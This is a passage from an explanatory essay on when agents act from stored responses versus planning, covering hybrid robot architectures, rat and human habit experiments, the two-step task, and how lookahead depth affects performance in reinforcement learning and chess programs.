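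Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The agent has to mark each of several variables true or false and can never change a mark. The goal is to satisfy a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". One wrong mark at the start can make the goal impossible to reach, so a policy that always marks correctly has in effect solved the puzzle. Most researchers believe no fast method can solve every puzzle of this kind.

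It is easy to make an agent respond quickly or use little memory if it doesn't have to do both. A decision tree can store the right action for every state and be quick to consult, but it may be exponentially large. A planner can instead compute a shortest plan from scratch at each step and output only the first action. This takes little memory but may take exponentially long, and it means the agent is searching at decision time.

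Jonsson and Bäckström also cite a result by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption, no small and fast universal plan can always find the shortest solution for certain goals, even in problems with blocks. Blockhead avoids this problem because it only has to build the stack, but it may dig out a buried block when an uncovered one would have worked.

Trained networks appear to face similar limits. *What Planning Problems Can a Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) finds that many planning domains have simple policies that work for any number of objects. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is an exception because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The paper concludes that fixed-size networks probably can't solve Sokoban in general, or the general problem of planning a robot's tasks and movements together. Stored responses are therefore most promising where mistakes can be undone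 and a longer route is acceptable.

By the end of the 1989 exchange, the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. Ginsberg had objected only to relying on preparation for everything, and never to preparing for likely events.

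### Adding a planner to a reactive robot

One compromise is to use stored responses for ordinary events and call a planner for the rest. Chapman thought such hybrids combined the worst features of both methods, since planning took too much computation and reactive systems did not look far enough ahead. Robot builders tried them anyway, partly because they had reached the limits of layered reactions.

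Gat's example of those limits is Herbert, a subsumption robot that looked for soda cans in an office. It was impressive for its time, but there is no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake. Its higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low layer could force a redesign of every layer above it. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, collected small objects reliably because their higher layers gave the lower ones advice or input instead. But giving either robot a different task required rewriting its program.

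Around 1990, at least three groups built robots with a fast reactive layer, a slow planning layer and a *sequencing* layer between them. Gat argues that this division follows from what each layer stores. The reactive layer stores almost nothing, the sequencing layer keeps a record of the past, and the planning layer makes predictions about the future. Predictions go out of date quickly, so only the slowest layer depends on them.

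Gat's robot Alfred, a cylinder a foot wide, shows what each layer can do. The reactive layer could follow walls, slow down near obstacles and steer around them. Its basic behaviours took under 200 lines of code. If an obstacle was on the left, Alfred turned right. If the obstacle was straight ahead, the reactive layer had no basis for choosing a side, so the sequencer chose.

Alfred needed only its reactive layer and sequencer for the first event at a 1993 robot contest, escaping from a furnished office. It wandered for a minute to work out where it was, then tried the three possible doors in turn until it got out. If a door didn't work within a time limit, the sequencer moved on. This required memory but no search, and Alfred came second.

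The second event was to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map but not its own starting position on it. It followed a wall and recorded its turns, while the planning layer searched the map for a place where a wall turned the same way. Once only one match remained, the planning layer could also work out routes. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot.

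The planning layer could find a route, but the robot needed its lower layers to follow it. Because those layers already provided reliable actions, a very simple planner was enough and took little work to add. Both of its algorithms were exhaustive searches, which were practical because the maze was small and the lower layers handled sonar errors and steering. Gat wrote that these algorithms were "trivial and uninteresting", and one person had written all the code for the contest in three days. This design suggests how a search process might grow out of useful parts, but a programmer designed the connections between Alfred's layers, whereas a trained system would have to learn them.

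The sequencer's ability to call a planner resembles an idea of Nils Nilsson's that Ginsberg discussed in 1989, in which one of the stored responses is "plan". Ginsberg accepted that this avoided the counting objection, but thought it turned a universal plan into little more than a store of ready-made plans. Such a store is still useful for a robot, because most of the time the robot doesn't need a new plan.

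### Reconsidering while acting

Sahota designed *reactive deliberation* for settings such as a football match, which, unlike Alfred's maze, change while the robot plans. Its two parts, an executor and a deliberator, run at the same time. The executor carries out one action at a time, such as following a path or driving to where the ball will be. The deliberator contains several modules, each with its own aim, such as shooting or defending the goal. Each module works out an action in some detail and makes a bid, which is an estimate of how useful the action would be now. The highest bid wins, and the bidding continues while the robot moves.

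The executor alone can intercept a ball but can't decide whether to do so. Its interception routine predicts the ball's movement from an internal model and computes one course, much like the imagined missile in *Selection vs Control*. The deliberator compares several possible actions by scoring them, though it usually commits to only one at a time. Sahota set the bidding rules by hand and tuned them after watching games.

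To test the design, Sahota built two simpler controllers from the same pieces of code. The "half-wit" reconsidered its choice only when an action had finished or run out of time, as a traditional planning robot would. The "no-wit" switched between attack and defence on a timer, whatever was happening. Radio-controlled cars 22 centimetres long then played ten-minute one-on-one games on a small pitch, moving at up to a metre a second.

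The full controller beat the half-wit 7–4 and the no-wit 11–1, and the half-wit beat the no-wit 6–3. Sahota took the 7–4 score as evidence that a robot in a fast-changing world should reconsider its choices often. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If each goal had been equally likely to go to either side, the full controller would still have scored at least seven of the eleven goals 27% of the time. A result at least as good as 11–1 would have occurred only about 0.3% of the time, so responding to the state of the game clearly helped. Two copies of the no-wit finished 8–2, which shows how much a single game can vary. Sahota also designed, tuned and tested all three controllers, and called for a more independent test.

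Robots announced in 2025 divide the work in a similar way, with trained networks in place of handwritten layers. In Helix, from the robotics company Figure, a large vision-and-language model interprets the scene and the request seven to nine times a second, while a smaller network controls the robot's movements 200 times a second. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, the slower model does more planning. It breaks a request, such as sorting rubbish by local recycling rules, into steps and passes instructions in ordinary language to a second model that moves the robot. Even the planning model may not search, since a language model can write a list of steps without comparing it with alternatives.

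## Habits and goal-directed action in animals

Anyone who reads Alfred's code can see that its planning layer searches and its reactive layer doesn't. It is harder to tell why a rat presses a lever that delivers food. The rat may press because it expects food and wants some, or because it has learned to press whenever it sees the lever.

Drummond and Niv (2024) trace these explanations to the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. In Thorndike's theory, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and an action, and the animal need not remember what the reward was. In Tolman's, the animal learns that the action leads to a particular outcome. If Tolman is right, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food should press less once it no longer wants the food, or once pressing no longer produces it. If Thorndike is right, the rat should keep pressing in both cases until new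 experience weakens the link.

Each prediction has its own test. In *outcome devaluation*, experimenters make the food unattractive by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. In *contingency degradation*, they break the connection between action and food, for instance by giving the animal as much food when it doesn't press as when it does. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) defines an action as *goal-directed* if it is sensitive to both changes. Researchers usually call an action a *habit* if it is sensitive to neither. A habit in this sense behaves like the output of a stored-response policy, whereas goal-directed action requires some knowledge of what the action leads to.

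### The rat experiments

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. Every rat acquired an aversion, so the treatment itself could not explain a difference between the groups.

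The rats could then press the lever again, but no food arrived, so they could not learn to stop by pressing and tasting the unpleasant food. Psychologists call this testing in *extinction*. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had apparently combined two facts learned at different times, that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad.

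A stored value can't explain the result any better than a stored response can. Like the values in the parcel building, it doesn't identify which outcome it came from, so it doesn't change when the animal learns an aversion to that outcome away from the lever.

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that practice can remove rats' sensitivity to devaluation. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Rats with such habits can still learn from bad results. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as untreated rats while no pellets came, but less once the pellets returned. Some attempts to replicate the effect of overtraining in animals have failed, according to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*.

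Brain damage can impair one kind of control while sparing the other. The *striatum* is a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex and from neurons that release dopamine. Rats with damage to its dorsolateral part, towards the top and side, learn to press fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining. Damage to the dorsomedial part, nearer the midline, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. It also removes their sensitivity to changes in contingency, according to *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity*. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, has similar effects.

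These results suggest that habits and goal-directed actions depend on partly different circuits, but they don't establish that the circuits compete. A rat that ignores devaluation after dorsomedial damage may be confused, or unable to recall which food the lever produces. Balleine and Dezfouli see the same weakness in ordinary devaluation tests, which infer a habit from finding no difference between groups. They also suggest that dorsolateral damage may have its effect just because it removes fast habits, which gives a slower goal-directed process time to act.

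### Overtraining people

Producing habits in people by the same method has been surprisingly hard. In 2009, however, Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then eat one of the snacks until they were full. The three-day group reduced their pressing for that snack less than the one-day group did.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failures to find an effect of this kind, two of them in attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the shock device from one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. Students who had trained longer were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had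 protected that wrist.

Two later groups also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of longer training. But most of their participants hardly changed their pressing after eating, and both groups concluded that one day of training had been enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Most of their 107 students adjusted their behaviour, and three days of training again produced no more habitual responding than one. Apparent habits were more common among students who had misunderstood the new rules and, in the two earlier datasets, among people whose desire for the snack fell less after eating.

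Contingency degradation hasn't solved the problem of detecting habits in humans. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a version of the test in which responding prevents the reward.

People may form habits but override them when they have time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave the habitual response when they had to answer very quickly, but the goal-directed one when they had longer to prepare. A test without time pressure could therefore miss a habit that has already formed.

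### Two controllers

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed a reason for having both kinds of control and a rule for choosing between them. One controller is model-based and searches a tree of possible futures to find the value of each action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

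Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The calculation ends at final states, where the controller uses the probability of reward it has learned for each. The other controller is model-free and *caches* one value for each action in each state. If the food loses its appeal, the tree controller's estimates change immediately, but the cached value stays the same until the animal experiences the result of the action again.

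The controllers make different kinds of error. A cached value moves towards the value of the next state, so a reward may take several trials to affect the value of earlier actions. The tree controller can apply each new fact to every action immediately, but errors can build up over a long calculation. Daw, Niv and Dayan represent this by adding some uncertainty for each step of search. Each controller estimates the variance of its own values, and the value with the lower variance is used for the choice.

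Suppose, with invented numbers, that limited experience gives the tree controller a variance of 0.020 early in training, and that each step of search adds 0.005. Evaluating a lever press takes two steps, pressing and then collecting the food from a tray, so the total is 0.030. If the cached value has a variance of 0.050, the tree controller controls pressing and the rat is sensitive to devaluation. After long training, experience might contribute only 0.004 to the tree controller's variance, for a total of 0.014, while the cached value's variance has fallen to 0.011, so the cached value now controls pressing. Reaching into the tray takes only one step of search, for a total variance of 0.009, so that action could remain goal-directed.

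In simulations, this rule reproduced the effects of moderate training and overtraining. It also explains why rats that press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Their experience is spread over more actions, so the cached values never become accurate enough to control behavior. Reaching into the food tray also stays sensitive to devaluation in the model and in rats, though the evidence from rats is limited.

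Daw, Niv and Dayan aimed to reproduce the pattern of known results, not to fit exact response rates. Much of their explanation depends on the uncertainty they chose to add to each search step. A more demanding test comes from experiments in which rats press less for a devalued food only after tasting it in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system must learn the food's new value. Daw, Niv and Dayan propose instead that tasting makes the tree controller more certain, so rats with a disabled caching system should not need the taste. Balleine and Dezfouli note that it is still unknown whether anything in the brain arbitrates between two such systems.

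### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment yields only a few informative trials, because the animal soon learns from the new situation. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that in effect changes the value of outcomes constantly. Seventeen people each had 201 trials, with two seconds for each choice.

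On every trial, the participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B reverses these probabilities, which never change. Each screen offers two more symbols, and choosing one of them may earn money. Each of these four symbols has its own chance of reward, which drifts slowly and independently between 25% and 75%. Participants knew that each first choice usually led to one particular screen, but they had to learn which.

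The informative trials are those on which a rare transition occurs. Suppose the best symbol on each screen has a value of 0.5, and a person chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. The value of the winning blue symbol might rise to 0.7. A model-based agent then recalculates its first choice:

$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$
$$Q(B) = 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.64$$

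The model-based agent now prefers B, because B usually leads to the blue screen. A simple model-free agent reinforces the choice it made, raising A's value from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaving B's at 0.5. The table shows which way each agent's preference moves after each kind of trial.

| Last trial | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
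| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

A model-free learner is more likely to repeat its first choice after any reward. A model-based learner is more likely to repeat it when the reward followed a common transition, but less likely when the reward followed a rare one. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in the group as a whole. The model-free pattern was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the model-based pattern in 10, and seven people showed both.

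They then fitted a model that mixes the values from the two controllers:

$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

The median $w$ was 0.39, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.29 to 0.59. In the example above, B's model-based value is 0.08 higher than A's, and A's model-free value is 0.20 higher than B's. With $w$ at 0.39, A's combined value is about 0.09 higher than B's, and B's would be higher only if $w$ were above 0.71. The weight applies to the values on every trial, so a $w$ of 0.39 does not mean that someone plans on 39% of trials and acts from habit on the rest.

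Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched people's choices. Researchers had previously linked this activity with model-free learning, and the two-controller theory had suggested a clearer separation. Daw and colleagues suggested that a model's predictions might help train stored responses, so that a person could later act on the results of planning without planning again.

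### Sophisticated habits

The interaction in the table doesn't require planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that remembers only which screen it reached on the last trial and whether it won. With two screens and two results, it has four possible memories and needs one stored response for each:

- After a reward on the pink screen, choose A.
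- After a reward on the blue screen, choose B.
- After no reward on the pink screen, choose B.
- After no reward on the blue screen, choose A.

If this agent chooses A, reaches the blue screen through a rare transition and wins, its table gives B next, as the planner's calculation would. It matches the planner's column in the other three cases too. The agent is a stored-response policy with memory, and it can learn its four responses by trial and error. It seems to plan because its state includes the last result as well as the two symbols on the screen.

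The danger is greatest in versions of the task simplified for animals. Planning earns almost no extra reward in the original task, so researchers changed it to increase the reward for good choices. In the version Akam, Costa and Dayan studied, common transitions occur 80% of the time and each screen offers a single action. One screen gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. A reward on the pink screen is therefore strong evidence that pink is the better screen. In the original task, the link between the last reward and the best next choice is much weaker, and the four-response agent produced only a slight interaction.

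This agent uses only the last trial, so an analysis of earlier trials can distinguish it from a planner. A second agent is harder to distinguish because it keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently better, with one stored response for each possibility. Starting from even odds, one reward on the pink screen raises the probability that pink is better to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance that the screens have swapped roles. The influence of past rewards on its choices declines gradually, much as it does for a planner. Akam, Costa and Dayan could still tell this agent from a planner by fitting models to their simulated choices, but they had to know about the agent and include it among the candidate models.

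Even the simple model-free agent can show the planner's signature in the simplified task. When the agent strongly prefers one symbol, that symbol is usually the better one, and better choices lead to more rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. Trials with these outcomes are therefore more likely to have begun with a strong preference, so the agent is more likely to repeat its choice after them. Statistically correcting for whether the choice was correct removed this false signature.

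Later tasks make fixed responses unreliable by reversing the transitions. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues, 2021), mice poked their noses into a top or bottom port, after which a port on the left or right lit up and might give water. In some periods the top port led to the left on 80% of trials, and in others it led to the right on 80%. The chances of water on each side also changed. A stored rule such as "after water on the left, choose the top port" therefore works in some periods and fails in others. Mice behaved very differently in a version with fixed transitions.

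The 17 mice chose the better first option on 68% of trials by the end of the periods in which one option was better. They adapted slightly faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did. But reversing the transitions also changes the behavioral signatures of planning. A planner must now keep learning where each port leads, so it is more likely to repeat a choice after a common transition, which confirms that the port leads where it expected. The mice tended to repeat choices after rewards and after common transitions, but the classic interaction between reward and transition was absent for the last trial and appeared only for earlier trials. The best-fitting model combined model-based and model-free control, with added terms for forgetting and for repeating past actions.

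An agent could still handle reversals with stored responses. It could track which side is giving more water and which port currently leads there, then look up the right port in a four-row table. It wouldn't compare options when choosing, but it would need to have learned which state follows each action. Good performance in this task is therefore stronger evidence for a transition model than for comparison at decision time.

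### Rival accounts of habit

All of this assumes that unplanned behaviour comes from cached values. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine have proposed instead that a habit is a *chunk*, a sequence of actions that the animal selects as a unit and then carries out without further decisions. For example, a person decides to tie their shoelaces but does not evaluate each loop.

Morris and Cushman (2019) explain in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* how chunks of actions can produce the model-free signature in the two-step task even if a planner chooses them. Suppose a person decides in advance to press left twice, whichever screen appears, and wins money after a rare transition. The person learns that "left, left" led to money and becomes more likely to choose it again. The person doesn't need to register which screen came in between, so the rare transition doesn't affect the next choice.

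This works because every win in the original task leads to the same picture of money. Morris and Cushman replaced the two results with scores from −5 to 5, which encourage people to treat each second-stage option as a separate destination whose value changes. A planner that uses chunks should then respond differently to common and rare transitions. In two experiments, people showed signs of both chunking and model-free learning of single actions. Chunking doesn't always make animals insensitive to reward. Yamada and Toda (2023), in *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, cite evidence that rats that had learned fixed sequences of actions still responded to changes in the reward's value.

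Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig removed value from habits altogether. In their account, an action becomes habitual because the animal repeats it, whether or not it pays. Each repetition changes the habit's strength $h$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining distance to 1:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(1-h)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $h$ starts at 0, the strength reaches 0.65 after 10 repetitions and over 0.99 after 50. Reward affects the strength only indirectly, by giving the animal a reason to repeat the action. This would explain the effect of overtraining without cached values. It also fits Daw and colleagues' experiment, in which people tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward, although that tendency could have other causes. Under this account, the model-free signature in the two-step task is evidence of learning from reward, not of habit. Morris and Cushman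 accept that their results would then concern some other kind of unplanned behaviour.

### Inferring a process from behaviour

An agent that searches can also be mistaken for a habitual one. Yamada and Toda simulated an animal whose responses, such as lever pressing, grooming and sniffing, form a network. The agent picks a response according to its reward and then searches for the shortest path to it. Training adds connections to lever pressing, so more of these paths run through it. When the food loses its value, the agent still presses the lever on its way to other responses, so it fails the devaluation test even though it searches for a path each time.

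A test can therefore exclude particular explanations if researchers have worked out what each one predicts. The two-step task provides hundreds of choices to analyse, but it also gives the animal as many chances to learn a rule that imitates planning. A devaluation test in extinction provides much less data, but the animal has had no chance to practise pressing for the food since learning to dislike it. Passing this test is good evidence that the animal uses knowledge of the outcome, but not that it compares several courses of action, because predicting that pressing produces the disliked food would be enough to make it stop.

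In the mouse experiment, Akam and colleagues also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, and found activity that predicted which side port a choice would lead to. Disrupting the region impaired the animals' use of observed transitions in later choices but not their simple learning from reward. This is more direct evidence for a transition model than choices alone can give, but it doesn't establish how many alternatives a mouse considers before choosing.

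## Looking one step or several steps ahead

Knowing which state follows from an action helps only if the agent can also judge how good that state is. The simplest way to combine the two is *one-step lookahead*. For each available action, the agent predicts the next state with its transition model and adds the immediate reward to the discounted stored value of that state. It then takes the action with the highest total:

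$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

If chance plays a part, the agent averages over the possible next states $s'$.

An agent that picks the action with the highest stored value $Q(s,a)$ also compares alternatives, but it needs no transition model because it never predicts a next state.

An agent that looks one step ahead and an agent with stored action values can behave identically until something changes. In setting 1 of the parcel building, with the parcel in room C, the coin-tosser's values are 0 at the left junction and 0.5 at the right one. One-step lookahead at the entrance gives 0 for the left door and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the right. The other agent already stores 0 and 0.45, so both go right. If a builder then swaps the corridors so that the left door leads to the right junction, the lookahead agent goes left as soon as it corrects its transition model, but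 the other agent keeps going right until experience has changed its stored values.

### Improving a policy

One-step lookahead can turn poor behaviour into good behaviour. The coin-tosser's value at the entrance is 0.225. An agent that looks one step ahead using the coin-tosser's values goes right, sees that the next left door brings a reward of 1, and takes it. It finds the parcel every time, which raises the value at the entrance to 0.9.

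This is an example of the *policy improvement theorem*. Take any policy $\pi$ and its exact value function $v^\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that looks one step ahead using $v^\pi$. Then, for every state,

$$v^{\pi'}(s) \ge v^\pi(s)$$

The two are equal everywhere only if $\pi$ was already optimal.

To see why, we can start with an agent that uses lookahead for its first action and then switches back to the old policy. Lookahead picks the action that is best if the old policy chooses every later one, so this agent does at least as well as the old policy from every state. An agent that uses lookahead for two actions takes the same first action, then does at least as well as the agent that has already switched back, so its total return can't be lower. The same argument covers three actions, four, and so on, until the agent always uses lookahead.

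*Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proves the same result for lookahead of any depth. A program can also repeat the process during training, computing the new policy's values and improving on them until nothing changes. Deeper lookahead needs fewer rounds, but each round takes more computation.

The theorem requires exact values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that lookahead often uses an approximate value function, which need not be the value of any policy. One wrong value can then hurt performance. If the agent in the parcel building believed that the left junction was worth 0.6, it would go left on every run and do worse than the coin-tosser.

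An agent that has the optimal policy's values needs to look only one step ahead to act optimally. Looking further ahead is useful because stored values are usually wrong.

### Looking further

An agent with lookahead depth $h$ simulates $h$ steps and uses a stored value only for the state where the simulation stops. When actions have certain results, the score for each sequence of actions is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_h + \gamma^h v(s_h)$$

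The agent finds the sequence with the highest score, takes its first action, and simulates again from the new state.

In the parcel building, an agent can reach the rooms in two steps, so an agent with a depth of 2 needs no stored values. This makes a large difference in setting 3, where someone shuffles the rooms before each run. An agent with a depth of 1 needs junction values that depend on the floor plan, and learning those values is most of the problem. An agent with a depth of 2 only has to read from the plan which room each route reaches.

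#### A limit on the loss

Suppose the transition model is perfect and every stored value is within $e$ of the best return possible from that state. The agent's expected return then falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}$$

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) attributes the result for a depth of 1 to Singh and Yee. The bound has a factor of 2 because the agent may overrate one next state by $e$ and underrate another by $e$, and so choose an action that is worse by up to $2\gamma e$. It could make a mistake of this size at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$.

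As Efroni and colleagues describe, looking $h$ steps ahead gives the same choice as looking one step ahead with values already refined $h-1$ times. Each refinement replaces a state's value with the best available total of reward and discounted next value, so an error in the next value shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each time. The final step therefore uses values with an error of at most $\gamma^{h-1}e$.

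The table gives the limit for a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, and the number of action sequences when every state offers three actions.

| Depth | Largest possible loss | Sequences to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 243 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 59,049 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a return above 10. Increasing the depth from 1 to 10 cuts the largest possible loss from 18% of that maximum to 7%, but multiplies the number of sequences by almost 20,000.

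A program can sometimes avoid this growth because many sequences pass through the same states. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes that dynamic programming, which updates the values of all states together, takes time proportional to the depth. Chess has too many states for this, so chess programs search a tree of moves from the current position.

#### What the limit leaves open

The formula describes the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. For example, if every stored value is too high by 0.1, the agent loses nothing, because the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

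*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another reason to expect lookahead to do better than the formula guarantees. It treats one-step lookahead as a step of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly replacing a curve with a straight line. Close to the solution, a Newton step typically leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, so fairly good values can produce a very good policy. According to the economics survey, only one of the $h$ steps gives this benefit, and each of the others just shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$.

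A smaller limit also doesn't mean that every extra step helps. Suppose there is no discounting, and a left door leads to a corridor, which leads to a room with two boxes, worth 5 and 10. A right door leads straight to a room with boxes worth 4 and 6. The old policy would open the 5 on the left or the 4 on the right, and the stored values are exact for that policy.

An agent that looks one step ahead compares 5 with 4 and goes left. When it reaches the boxes, it sees the 10 and takes it. An agent that looks two steps ahead can already see the 6 on the right, but on the left it sees only as far as the room, which has a stored value of 5. It goes right and gets 6. Both agents do better than the old policy, as the theorem requires, but the one that looks only one step ahead gets more. An agent that looks three steps ahead would see the 10 from the start.

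Errors in the transition model are a further problem, since each simulated step may add to them. Sikchi and colleagues analysed agents that learn both their model and their values. Looking more steps ahead made value errors matter less but made model errors matter more, so lookahead should help most when the values are less reliable than the model. They argue that this is likely when data are scarce, and their simulated robots did learn from less experience with lookahead.

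### How much lookahead has gained

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero both combined trained networks with lookahead. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes the gain over the trained networks alone as "often dramatic" and the lookahead as more important than the training. Chess experiments can measure the gain separately for one step of lookahead and for a longer search.

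Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish to label positions from 10 million human games, and trained networks to predict its judgments. They compared three kinds of prediction, which correspond closely to three ways of choosing an action:

- A move predictor takes a position and returns the move it thinks Stockfish would choose. This is a stored response.
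- An action-value predictor takes a position and a move and estimates the chance of winning. The program runs it on every legal move and plays the highest-rated one.
- A state-value predictor takes only a position. The program uses the rules of chess to produce the position after each legal move, then picks the one that is worst for the opponent. This is one-step lookahead.

When the three networks learned from the same games, the action-value network was 492 Elo points stronger than the move predictor, and the state-value network was 257 points stronger. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. But each position gave the action-value network a training example for every legal move, so it had about 30 times as many examples as the others. When all three had the same number of examples, the action-value network led the move predictor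 by 252 points and the state-value network led it by 264. The 12-point difference between those leads is within the margin of error.

Predicting the next position therefore had no clear advantage over reading stored action values. Both beat the move predictor, but the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing moves, because the move predictor learned only which move was best, not how good the others were. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training it on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap.

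A better comparison uses the same program in different ways. AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero have networks that produce a move prediction and a value. Either program can play the predicted move, use the values to look one step ahead, or use both outputs to guide a longer search. Ruoss and colleagues tested all three methods. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) later tested the first two with a new type of network and an older one. Their results are in the last two rows of the table.

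| Program and network | Predicted move | One-step lookahead | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, T82 network | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, 195-million-parameter convolutional network | 2096 | 2168 | Not reported |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2374 | 2466 | Not reported |

These are tournament Elo ratings, which depend on the other players in the tournament, so comparisons within a row are the most reliable.

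One step of lookahead gained between 72 and 215 points. It requires one run of the network for each legal move, or about 30 runs in a typical position. The longer search used up to 400 runs, about 13 times as many, and gained a further 440 to 478 points. One-step lookahead evaluates every legal move equally, including the terrible ones, while the longer search returns repeatedly to promising moves and follows them several moves deep.

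A better network can improve play more than a step of lookahead does. The Chessformer reached a rating of 2374 by playing the moves it predicted. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2299 in the same tournament, although it evaluated every legal move and needed about 56 times as much computation. The Chessformer may still look ahead internally, since researchers have found evidence of lookahead inside networks of this kind.

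#### Puzzles, ratings and hidden help

The benefit of lookahead tends to look larger on chess puzzles than in ordinary games. For Leela's convolutional network, one step of lookahead raised puzzle accuracy from 82.1% to 92.5% but increased playing strength by only 72 points. Puzzles usually have a single winning move, while an ordinary game has many positions where several moves are good enough.

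Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found that puzzle performance and playing strength can move in opposite directions. A Chessformer that they trained further on puzzles alone made the largest puzzle gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo points. They also warned against calling these networks grandmasters. Ruoss and colleagues rated one such network at 2299 in a tournament against other programs, but it had a rating of 2895 against people playing fast games online.

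The main method uses one-step lookahead during training. The network plays itself, and after each move the program compares the value of the new position with that of the old one. If the move improved the player's chances, training makes it more likely. During play, the trained network returns a move in a single pass, without comparing next positions. After about two thousand training steps, puzzle accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength was the same or slightly higher. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, it had ranked the correct move second, so comparing its top two moves accurately would have fixed most of its failures.

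The program that Ruoss and colleagues tested also had some help from search. When it was winning easily, it could rate several moves at almost 100% and drift between ways of winning. In one game it passed up a checkmate in three moves for one in five, because its values had no discount factor to favour the quicker win. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore let Stockfish choose among them. It also looked one step ahead, but only to check whether its next move would repeat a position for the third time, which leads to a draw.

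### When deeper search chooses worse

In a 1979 doctoral thesis and later papers, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that searching deeper can lead to worse moves, an effect called *lookahead pathology*. The early examples were artificial two-player games with *minimax* search. In minimax, the program assumes that it will always choose the best move for itself and that its opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the program.

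A small calculation shows how this can happen. A player has two possible moves. After the good move, the player is winning whatever the opponent does. After the bad move, one of the opponent's ten replies leaves the player losing. The player judges positions with a function that labels each one "won" or "lost" and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position.

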